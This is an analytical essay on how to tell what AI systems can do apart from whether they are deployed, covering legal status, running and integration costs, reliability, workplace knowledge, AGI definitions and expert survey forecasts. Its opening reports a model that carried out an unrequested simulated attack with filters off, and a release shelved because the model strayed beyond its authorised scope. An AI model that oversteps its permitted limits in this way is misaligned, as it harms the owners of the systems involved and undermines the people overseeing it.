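Sometimes the developer keeps an able system from doing a job. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported the same month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but a security firm using it can't conclude from those refusals that the underlying model is unable to do the work.

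OpenAI's description of its model isn't neutral evidence, since a reputation for power may attract customers and investors. But the UK's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, which is close to a literal removal test. The Next Web reported that the model completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to attack those targets, which is also a reason for OpenAI to keep the filters on.

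A later decision by OpenAI was different. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An employee who keeps entering systems he has no permission to enter is bad at his job, even if he does excellent work in them. For work that requires staying within set limits, the model's behaviour was a lack of ability, and releasing it would have exposed that.

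### Employers who don't know what a system can do

An employer's ignorance of what a system can do is a barrier outside the system's ability, because telling the employer doesn't change the system. Even researchers can be unaware of an ability. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions, and the share that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model hadn't changed, but until someone tried those words, no customer could have known to pay for the better answers.

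More recent evidence comes largely from companies that sell AI. In *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that 19% of the people who used its business product at least monthly had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never used its reasoning features. OpenAI benefits if readers conclude that its customers should use the product more. Some of the 19% presumably have no data to analyse, so the figures don't measure how much useful ability goes unused.

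The public-sector worker who used Claude on a personal laptop has no product to sell, and thinks even the office's basic chatbot could help with editing, which is much of the work. But most colleagues who mention AI say it makes things up all the time. Their impression may be outdated, or they may have noticed errors the worker missed. To find out, the office could have the chatbot and a colleague edit the same hundred documents, and have someone grade the results without knowing which edits were the chatbot's. If the chatbot did as well, only the colleagues' beliefs would have been keeping the office from using it.

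### Jobs that consist partly in a legal status

Some jobs require a particular legal status. A retired lawyer might write a flawless judgment, but it wouldn't decide the case, because only a judge's ruling binds the parties. A notary's seal gives a document a standing that an equally careful neighbour's signature doesn't.

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate an existing activity from rules that create one. Speed limits regulate driving, which people did before the limits existed, whereas checkmate is possible only because chess has rules. New York's rule that drivers keep a hand on the wheel also regulates driving, which would continue without it. The rules that give a judge's rulings their force help to create the job of judge. If a legislature abolished them, that job would no longer exist for a machine to do.

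The removal test still works if the legislature extends the status instead of abolishing it. Suppose the legislature appointed an AI system as a small claims judge without changing the system. If the system's rulings were as well reasoned as human judges' and survived appeal as often, it had lacked only the appointment. Similarly, women who wanted to be solicitors before 1919 needed admission to the profession as well as skill.

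The law can more easily permit an AI system to do a job than make it accountable for the work. When an engineer signs the drawings for a bridge, she states that the design is sound and risks her licence and livelihood if it isn't. An AI system might check the drawings better than any engineer, but it would have no livelihood to lose, even if the law called it an engineer. The law could instead make the system's developer liable for the bridge, which would split the old job between a machine that does the engineering and a company that bears the liability. If a human engineer still signs, she may check every calculation, which repeats much of the work, or she may sign without reading the drawings and contribute only by being someone to hold responsible.

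The Minneapolis ordinance would have created an extreme example of a legal barrier unrelated to ability. Because the monitor would have had to be a licensed human in the driver's seat, within reach of the brakes, no improvement in the car could have enabled it to do the monitor's job, even if the monitor never touched the controls.

In some roles, who decides matters as much as how well they decide. A defendant has a jury partly so that ordinary citizens, and not only officials, have a say in whether the state may punish him. A machine that predicted every verdict correctly would give him the same result without the protection of having citizens decide it.

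A machine that can do everything a notary does has the ability to do the job, even if the law doesn't yet allow it to be a notary. If "can do the job" also required legal status, a machine could gain or lose the ability whenever the law changed, as it could under the adoption definition. Someone forecasting how many notaries will have work in 2035 needs to know both what machines can do and what the law allows. If legal status counted towards Alexander's AGI threshold of 90% of knowledge work jobs, a country could prevent AGI from ever arriving there by legally reserving 11% of those jobs for humans.

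## Cost, reliability and workplace knowledge as disputed cases

Suppose an accountant charges $200 to prepare a small firm's tax return, and an AI system would use $1,000 of computing to prepare one just as good. No firm would choose the system at that price, but many would if it cost $20. The removal test seems to easily classify the cost as a barrier outside the system's ability, because the system would prepare the return if somebody else paid.

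But the removal test requires the system to stay the same, and costs sometimes fall because the system has changed. If the supplier accepts a smaller profit or finds cheaper chips, the same system might cost $20. If the supplier instead releases a new model that needs a fiftieth of the computing, that model is a different, better system, and the old one still costs $1,000.

Mistakes and missing knowledge are hard to classify too. A firm may reject the system because it gets one return in fifty wrong, or because it doesn't know that this client's "travel" account includes spending on the owner's boat. A person could check the returns or explain the account, but it isn't obvious whether that would remove an obstacle to deployment or supply an ability the system lacks.

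### The cost of running a system

The cost of running a language model on a task is roughly the number of tokens it processes multiplied by the price per token. The number of tokens depends on the model and its setup, whereas the price also depends on chips, electricity and the seller's profit.

These costs vary greatly. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares AI agents on data analysis at list prices from October 2026. A task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, about 150 times less. Sharing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on how the model tended to work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use differs widely between coding problems and between repeated runs on the same problem, so even a single model's cost is hard to predict.

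Cost also rises as a model approaches the limit of what it can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated an hourly rate for AI agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need. A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so it could be much cheaper than an engineer for short jobs but no cheaper for longer ones. Ord's figures cover models from 2025, and he suspects the costs for OpenAI's models are overestimates.

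*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year from 2024 to 2025. If tax returns followed the same trend, the $1,000 system would cost no more than the $200 accountant within a year, and $20 after 20 to 29 months. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. So a good part of the saving came from improvements in the technology itself, not from cheaper access to the same computation.

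Estimates from 2026 of how fast AI prices are falling disagree because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in September, say the price of AI is falling thirteenfold each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports an estimate of the same size by Emberson and Roodman, who tracked the lowest price of reaching each level of performance on tasks. Zhu's own index covers models across the market, and shows that quality-adjusted list prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last seven months.

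Zhu could not establish whether the cost of a completed task had risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, too few to test the thirteenfold estimate. A firm that always switches to the cheapest adequate model may save far more than Zhu's index indicates.

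A firm that always wants the best model may save nothing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. But *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that a model may cost more either because it is completing tasks that would have taken a person longer, or because it costs more relative to a person on the same task. The model becomes less competitive with human workers on cost only in the second case.

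### The cost of fitting a system into a firm

Even a system that costs almost nothing to run can be too expensive to install. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied this problem in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched the US government's database of occupational tasks and found 414 in non-farm businesses that a vision system could in principle do, such as inspecting products on an assembly line. They asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a worker had to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running an equally accurate system for five years and compared it with the cost of the workers' time.

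"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage takes up about 6% of their work, so the bakery spends roughly $14,000 a year on it. In the paper's main estimates, engineers would charge $1,765,000 to set up a vision system for these checks and $242,840 a year to maintain it. A chain with 1,000 bakers on the same pay would spend $2.9 million a year on the checks, so it could recover the engineering costs within a year. Only the chain would buy the system, even though it might recognise mouldy flour equally well for both businesses.

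Svanberg and colleagues found that firms across the American economy could profitably automate tasks accounting for only 23% of the pay that went to vision work. When they assumed that data and computing were free and that each firm needed only a small engineering team, the share rose to 49%, so about half of this work would still not have been worth automating.

For most of the other 77%, nobody had built a system that could do the work. A general vision model may need thousands of labelled pictures before it can recognise spoiled ingredients in a particular bakery. Training it on those pictures gives it a new ability, while connecting the finished system to the bakery's cameras only puts that ability to use. The cost of fitting AI into a firm usually includes both kinds of work.

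The 2024 study is also becoming dated. A baker can now show a photograph to a general-purpose AI model without commissioning a system, although she would still have to find out how often it misses mould. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended the method to let firms automate part of a task. They found that when each firm acts alone, about 11% of the pay for vision work is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The 2024 percentage came from a different economic model, so the two figures don't show that automation has become less attractive. The share worth automating rises sharply when many firms use one system and split the cost of developing it.

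### Whether ability should include a price limit

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) gave what he considered the most defensible definition of AGI, an "economic definition". Such a system could do a large majority, say 90%, of economically important tasks that don't involve physically handling things. It would need very little instruction and would have to compete with an average human professional on speed, cost and quality. The $1,000 tax system would fail this standard on price alone. Some researchers have similarly asked experts in surveys when machines will do work "better and more cheaply" than people.

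It makes sense to judge an AI's ability within some limit on resources, because with unlimited computing even a program that writes at random would eventually produce a correct tax return. We also count speed as part of human ability, since a typist who needs a week for each letter can't do the job. An AI's user can often pay for more speed by running many copies at once, so a time limit restricts little unless resources are limited too.

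However, a limit in dollars has odd consequences. Suppose a system prepares returns for $150 while accountants charge $200. If a chip shortage doubled the system's cost, the system would count as losing the ability to prepare returns, even though it prepared them as well as before. The same would happen if accountants responded to the new competition by cutting their fee to $100, which they might do sooner if the system were better at taking their customers.

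Togelius rejects the economic definition for another reason: the tasks people will pay for depend on the technology they already have. Trained monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and spellchecking is no longer a job because computers do it. He argues that the definition, taken literally, means civilisation has already reached AGI several times. Basing it on the tasks of January 2025 would make AGI mean something different a year later. Requiring a system to do all future tasks as well would make the definition untestable. These are serious problems for choosing the tasks, but removing cost from the definition would not solve them.

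It seems best to treat the amount of computing as a background condition and state its price separately. "The system can prepare this return with two hours of computing on eight chips" remains true if chips become more expensive, and an employer can work out the current cost.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, describes how testers can report either a model's score at a high level of spending or the lowest spending at which it reaches a chosen score. An employer deciding whether to replace the accountant needs the second figure. That figure also distinguishes a model that can't do the work from one that is merely expensive, because it doesn't exist if the model can't reach the score at any level of spending.

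### Reliability over many steps

Suppose that preparing a tax return takes 100 steps, and the system gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and any one of them spoils the return, the chance of a correct return is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So a system that almost never makes a mistake on any single step still gets nearly two in three returns wrong. The table shows how quickly the problem grows.

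| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation underestimates the reliability of a system that corrects its own mistakes. If the system corrected nine errors out of ten, its effective success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and it would get 90% of the returns right. Human accountants also make mistakes and correct them before anyone else sees the return.

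Ord has proposed a similar model based on the length of a task, which *Agent economics* summarises. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time and its risk of failure stays constant, it completes two-hour tasks 25% of the time and four-hour tasks about 6% of the time. For an agent with a half-life of *h* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

*P* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

By this formula, the agent with a one-hour half-life would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. Even a 16-hour half-life would extend this only to 14 minutes. Real agents don't have a constant risk of failure, but the formula shows that an employer who needs 99% reliability can learn little from a 50% success rate.

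Unreliability also raises the cost of work. Suppose that each attempt at a return costs $20, an accountant charges $80 to check it, and the system succeeds half the time. If the accountant catches every error and the system starts again after each failure, the average cost of a correct return is

($20 + $80) ÷ 0.5 = $200.

This is what the accountant charged to do the work herself.

People can sometimes make a system more reliable without changing the model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a coding task that an agent solved 47% of the time with the original problem description and little reasoning. With more reasoning, it succeeded 99% of the time. Across ten more structured versions of the instructions, it averaged 99.6%. This task was not typical, since the agent did well on most of the others in the study under any instructions. But it shows that a success rate should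 be reported with the instructions and level of spending that produced it. An expert who has to spend an hour writing those instructions is also doing some of the work.

### Average success and trust

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what an AI system can do and what it does dependably. According to Second Thoughts, they regard this gap as a major barrier to building agents that can automate real work. Their use of "capability" includes things a system does only some of the time, but an employer who asks whether a system can do a job wants to know whether it can do the job dependably. If a job requires 99% of returns to be correct, a system that gets 90% right can't yet do the job.

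An average also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Suppose two systems each process 95% of a firm's invoices correctly. The first fails only on handwritten invoices, so the firm gives those to a clerk and lets the system handle the rest. The second makes mistakes that look like its correct work, so a clerk has to check every invoice. The firm can trust only the first with most of the job. A system that made random mistakes could be almost as useful as the first if it reliably flagged uncertain results.

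The seriousness of the mistakes also matters. An error on one invoice in a hundred is a nuisance if the error is a misspelled supplier's name, but could bankrupt the firm if it is a payment to a fraudster.

AI systems can also perform much worse outside the conditions in which their developers tested them. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals had deployed the tool before it could do the job.

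Employers can also demand more reliability than the job requires. Svanberg and colleagues set their standard at the accuracy a human worker would need to keep the job. If an AI tax system makes fewer and less serious mistakes than a firm's current accountants, but the firm rejects it because it expects software to be perfect, that demand prevents deployment even though the system is reliable enough for the job. If nobody has measured the mistakes, the firm may be right to hesitate, but its hesitation isn't evidence of how reliable the system is.

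### Knowledge of a particular workplace

Reliability often depends on knowing how a particular firm works. Patel thinks people underestimate how much of this knowledge most jobs require. He says workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge learned on the job, and that these tasks vary from person to person and from day to day. He therefore doubts that developers could automate even one job by training a fixed set of skills into a model beforehand.

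His example of the biologist who has to recognise macrophages on her laboratory's slides resembles the bakery case. Engineers could probably train a model for either task, but the small bakery would lose money on a project that saved only 6% of its bakers' time.

In principle, a firm could instead write everything down and give it to the model, though Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words. For example, an AI that reads every message in the company's archive won't learn that the finance director ignores reports longer than a page unless someone has mentioned it in writing.

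A system without this knowledge may perform badly because it lacks capability or because it lacks context. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, quotes Soren Larson's view that agents save people time only when they have enough context, and that capability isn't the problem. The essay compares an agent without that context to a personal assistant on the first day at work, who may be competent but still book a 6 a.m. flight because nobody has mentioned that the boss hates early mornings.

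The essay also reports that people from AI laboratories, universities and companies broadly agreed in a discussion that learning and memory would be among the last obstacles to AI matching people. This suggests the other explanation, that the system would not learn enough even if people told it what it needed to know.

Patel favours the second explanation, though he doesn't expect the problem to disappear all at once. In December 2025 he predicted that within a year a laboratory would release something it called continual learning, but that AI systems might take another five to ten years to learn as well as a person does. If progress is that gradual, systems may be able to learn some jobs long before others.

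### Comparison with a new hire

A firm could find out which explanation is right by comparing the system with a new employee. The 2025 essay gives the example of a support specialist at a software company, who has to learn the common problems, find answers in internal documents, keep up with new bugs and know when to ask for help. For three months, the company could give an AI system and a new hire the same documents, access to colleagues and corrections. It would test both with unfamiliar customer problems on the first day and again each month.

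Suppose an AI system and a new hire each solve 40% of the problems on the first day, and the new hire solves 85% after three months. If the system also reaches 85%, it lacked only workplace knowledge, and rejecting it after the first day would have been like dismissing an employee before training her. If it reaches only 45%, it lacks an ability that the job requires. If the system instead starts at 70% and stays there, it would outperform the new hire for the first few weeks, and a short trial would make it look like the better choice.

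To compare the system fairly with a person, the company should give both the same calendar time, even though the system can read the documents in minutes. If the system keeps its own notes and consults them later, that should count as learning, just as it would for a person with a notebook. But if an engineer decides what goes into the notes, the engineer is doing part of the learning. And if the supplier replaces the model after six weeks, the company can't treat the results as the progress of a single system.

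Access to information may be harder to equalise. If the new hire learns about a bug over lunch, the system can't learn about it unless someone passes it on. If privacy rules keep the system from seeing customer records that the new hire can read, its poor results may reflect the rules rather than its ability to learn.

Written knowledge also has a running cost. Companies sometimes give data agents a "semantic layer", which explains the terms and tables in their databases. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, adding one raised the cost of a task by 10% to 90%, depending on the type of model. An analyst who has memorised the same definitions doesn't charge more each time she uses them. A system that relies on notes might therefore learn the job as well as she does and still cost more to employ.

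In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test that used tasks from its own staff's work. Kelly Hong reported that none of six models met the organisation's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capabilities. This is good evidence that a high benchmark ranking doesn't guarantee success in a particular workplace, but it doesn't show whether the models fell short because they lacked knowledge of Epoch or would have done so even with it.

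Epoch could study this by correcting the same models for several months and then testing them on new tasks. It would also need to know how new employees do in their first week, since some might fail the original tasks too.

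## Definitions that ask what could be done rather than what is done

Epoch AI's staff judged the models by the standard they apply to employees. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed judging AI in general this way two decades earlier, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they were "able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and people could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably.

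Because Nilsson wrote "able", a law against machine accountants wouldn't lower the score on his test. He didn't settle who decides what counts as acceptable performance. He hoped for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do a job, and his test sets no limit on the teaching.

Other definitions are less clear about whether the system has to be in use. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and arguably a system nobody uses isn't outperforming anyone. METR's *AGI* defines it as AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", which sounds like AI that firms have already adopted. But METR also thinks AGI may or may not cause mass unemployment, depending partly on adoption rates and regulation. That makes sense only if AGI could exist before firms adopt it.

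### Definitions that set deployment aside

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this ambiguity in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One of their principles is to "focus on potential, not deployment". A system qualifies once it has shown it can do the required tasks well enough, even if its developer never releases it. They wanted to exclude "non-technical hurdles", such as legal and social barriers, and thought requiring deployment could also raise ethical and safety concerns. Their standard is clearer than Nilsson's because a "Competent" system has to match at least the median skilled adult. But they left the choice of tasks to future benchmarks and set no limit on cost or preparation.

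AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, makes a similar distinction in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. Under its definition, high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and her colleagues told participants to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member.

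These instructions set aside bans, slow purchasing and jobs that legally require a person, but not cost, so a flawless system that cost more than an accountant would not qualify. They also leave unclear whether a machine is "unaided" if engineers spent months connecting it to an employer's records.

Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is about how fast AI might go from doing some cognitive tasks to doing all of them. He defines AI as able to "readily" automate a task if organisations could do the necessary engineering and rearrange their work within a year, and would profit from doing so. A firm's reluctance to start doesn't affect whether a task meets this definition, but the state of its computers might. If a startup could connect an AI system in a week and an old bank would need three years, the AI could readily do the startup's accounts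 but not the bank's.

The "drop-in remote worker" needs much less adaptation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined an agent that "joins your company, is onboarded like a new human hire", uses the same software as its colleagues and completes projects lasting weeks. He also thought firms might take so long to integrate earlier, less capable models that drop-in workers would arrive first. If so, low adoption of the earlier models would be weak evidence that drop-in workers were far off.

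The phrase doesn't specify which remote workers the agent must replace, or when. A client who would have posted a small writing job on a freelancing site in 2022 might now give it to a chatbot instead. The jobs left on the site would then be the ones chatbots do badly, so AI could keep improving and still be unable to do most of them. A definition can avoid this by fixing a date. Aguilera Briones mentions a forecasting threshold that requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

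*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it performs a job and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once agents could pass the test for half of "money-weighted" jobs. Because the employer doesn't know the agent is an AI, the result doesn't depend on the employer's prejudice against machines or on any rule reserving the job for people. The test requires only one employer to deploy the agent, not wide adoption.

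An employer can still make a bad hire, especially if the mistakes appear only after the trial. Weighting by money also affects what "half" means. Suppose a town employs 100 clerks at $40,000 a year and 20 doctors at $250,000. An AI that passed only as a doctor would cover 56% of the pay but 17% of the jobs.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to jobs, as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts human psychological tests to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability that would matter a great deal in any job that people learn by doing.

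Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measurement is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They test what educated people commonly know and can do, not specialised knowledge with economic value, so an AI with a perfect score might still need training to work as an accountant. And since their definition requires every ability, an AI could take over much paid work while scoring well below 100%.

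The table compares how these definitions treat setup and cost.

| Definition | Setup allowed | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Teaching, with no stated limit | None stated |
| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | Unclear, since the machines must be "unaided" | Cheaper than human workers |
| *Levels of AGI* | Not specified | None stated |
| Davidson's "readily" | Up to a year | Must be profitable |
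| Drop-in remote worker | About what a new employee gets | None stated |
| Mann's economic Turing test | Whatever the agent's supplier does before the job starts | Whatever the employer agrees to pay |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Not specified for jobs | None stated |

Because of these differences, a single system can meet some definitions and fail others. Suppose an AI does accounts as well as the median accountant, but needs six months of engineering at each firm and costs 50% more to run than an accountant's salary. It meets the standard in *Levels of AGI* for this kind of work. It fails the AI Impacts definition because of its cost, and it isn't a drop-in worker because of the engineering it needs. Davidson would accept the six months of engineering but not the higher cost. The system could pass Mann's test if its supplier did the engineering beforehand and took a loss by charging only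 an accountant's salary.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked some participants in the 2023 survey about high-level machine intelligence and others about "full automation of labor". They defined labour as fully automated once machines "could be built" to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They repeated the instruction about feasibility and the exception for jurors. Yet the forecasts gave an even chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047, but did not give an even chance of all occupations being fully automatable until 2116.

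These years are not the answers of a typical participant. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that participant *i*'s curve gives to the milestone arriving by year *t*, then the combined forecast for *n* participants is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] ÷ *n*.

The reported year is when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. The combined forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Counting from 2023, the dates for occupations are 3.5 times as far away as those for tasks at the 10% level and 3.9 times as far at the 50% level. The two forecasts therefore differ throughout, and not only because a few people expect some jobs to last for centuries.

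It is hard to see why occupations should take longer. An occupation consists of tasks, and if deciding which to do next is part of the work, that is a task too. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The definitions make the result stranger, because full automation requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work, whereas high-level machine intelligence requires machines that can already do it.

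The gap has appeared in every edition. The 2016 forecast for tasks was 2061. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation in that edition were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The combined forecasts since then are as follows.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
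| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest edition. It says the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large. The team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed answers from 1,580, and they think people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect anything the participants learned from the models of 2025 and 2026.

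#### Possible explanations

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently because of its wording. The 2023 survey found a large one. Grace and colleagues asked half of the participants for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The predicted wait for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. This can't easily explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because Grace and colleagues used both wordings for both questions and gave them equal weight. But it shows that a small change in wording can double the wait that experts predict.

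The instructions also differed, since only participants asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Participants who feared a war or a ban on research might therefore have given later dates for occupations. But this could explain the whole gap only if participants were extremely pessimistic. The forecast for tasks rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it was probably around 30% in 2037, when the forecast for occupations was 10%. Participants would have had to expect disruption to prevent automation by 2037 in about two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have happened.

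The order of the questions may have had more influence. Before giving a date for full automation, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon dealing with an unexpected bleed may give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. The most common answers for the last occupations were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. The participants, as AI researchers, presumably know the difficulties of those jobs better than those of driving a truck.

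Grace and colleagues also suggest that the word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, or that some participants forecast adoption despite the instruction. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reads the later date as a forecast of adoption, showing "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". The survey's wording rules out that reading of the question, but some participants may have understood it that way. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people both when machines will be able to do all occupations and when they actually will. If people asked both questions gave a much earlier date for the first, expectations about adoption probably influenced the original answers.

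Until someone does this, nobody should use the 69 years as an estimate of the diffusion gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) proposes combining the answers to both questions. This uses more of the data and would be reasonable if both groups were thinking about the same event. But if some participants were thinking about adoption, the combined date would mix the two things the instruction was supposed to separate.

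Asking people about their own jobs may produce clearer answers. In *The AI expectations gap*, an Anthropic survey, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to be able to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and about equally strongly. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how that would affect unemployment. A survey that asked only about unemployment could not have shown this. But the groups have different jobs, so part of the gap may exist because Anthropic's work is easier for AI to do.

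### Whether feasibility can be tested without deployment

Even if everyone understood what it means to say that an AI could do a job, it might be hard to tell when that had become true. Aguilera Briones objects that feasibility is hard to settle without deployment. A claim that an employer could use a machine, unlike a count of the machines it already uses, depends on what would happen in a trial that nobody has run. Aguilera Briones adds that measuring feasibility across the economy would be an enormous and disputed task.

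The objection is strongest against definitions that leave their terms vague. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI's charter doesn't specify where one occupation ends and another begins, or what quality, supervision, cost and time the comparison assumes. Two people could watch the same AI do the same work and still disagree about whether it had met the definition. More deployment wouldn't resolve this, because even if half the country's firms used the AI with heavy supervision, the two could still disagree about whether it was doing the job.

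The remedy is to state the terms before the trial. Aguilera Briones writes that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed", so the terms must specify what would count as failure.

### A trial for payroll clerks

Payroll clerks are a convenient example because many can work remotely and their mistakes can usually be checked. Each month they collect hours worked, calculate pay and deductions, file tax forms and answer questions from staff who think their pay is wrong. Suppose 40 companies, each with about 400 employees, need a clerk. Trial organisers randomly assign an AI system to 20 of them and a newly hired person to each of the other 20. The organisers publish these terms in advance.

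| Term | What the organisers fix |
|---|---|
| Job | The duties of a remote payroll clerk as they stood in January 2026, including email but not telephone calls |
| Standard | Over a year, no higher a rate of wrong payslips or serious errors than the human clerks, who all have two years' experience, and replies to staff that are acceptable at least as often |
| Setup time | Four weeks, with up to 40 hours of an engineer's time at each company |
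| Help allowed | Two hours a week of a manager's time for questions, but nobody corrects the work before it goes out |
| Cost ceiling | $5,000 a month, which is what a human clerk costs the company |
| Judges | Payroll managers from other companies, who don't know which clerks are software |

The trial lasts a year because some of the hardest work comes when the tax year ends. The organisers tell staff at all 40 companies beforehand that their clerk may be software, but not whether it is. The clerks use similar names, and the software sends its replies during office hours and at a human pace, since an answer at 3 a.m. would reveal that it isn't human. At the end, the organisers ask the judges to guess which clerks were software. If the judges do much better than chance, the blinding has failed and prejudice may have affected their ratings.

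Each group produces 20 × 400 × 12 = 96,000 payslips. Suppose the human clerks get 1% of them wrong and the AI gets 0.8% wrong, with no serious errors in either group. The judges also read 1,000 email exchanges from each group, and find 94% of the human clerks' replies acceptable but only 81% of the AI's. The AI tends to repeat the rules to people whose problem is that someone applied the wrong rule. On these terms, the AI can't do the job, even though it calculates pay more accurately than the human clerks do.

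If a later version matches the human clerks on email too, the organisers then have to check its cost. Forty hours of engineering at $150 an hour costs $6,000, or $250 a month if the company spreads it over two years. That leaves $4,750 a month under the cost ceiling for running the system. If running it costs $7,000 a month, the organisers should report that the AI met the standard but exceeded the ceiling. They should also publish how much computing it used, so employers can recalculate the cost when prices fall.

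Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, have already used experienced workers as judges, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They included a standard of "minimally sufficient quality". Testing separate tasks like this is much cheaper than running a year-long trial at 20 companies, but it doesn't show whether an AI would remember in November what a manager told it in March.

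The payroll trial does deploy the AI, but only at 20 companies, a tiny part of the economy, so the trial can settle whether the AI meets these terms while adoption remains close to zero. If the law allowed only a human clerk's versions to be sent out, the organisers would lose some evidence, because they couldn't see how an angry employee would respond to the AI's reply.

#### What the trial would miss

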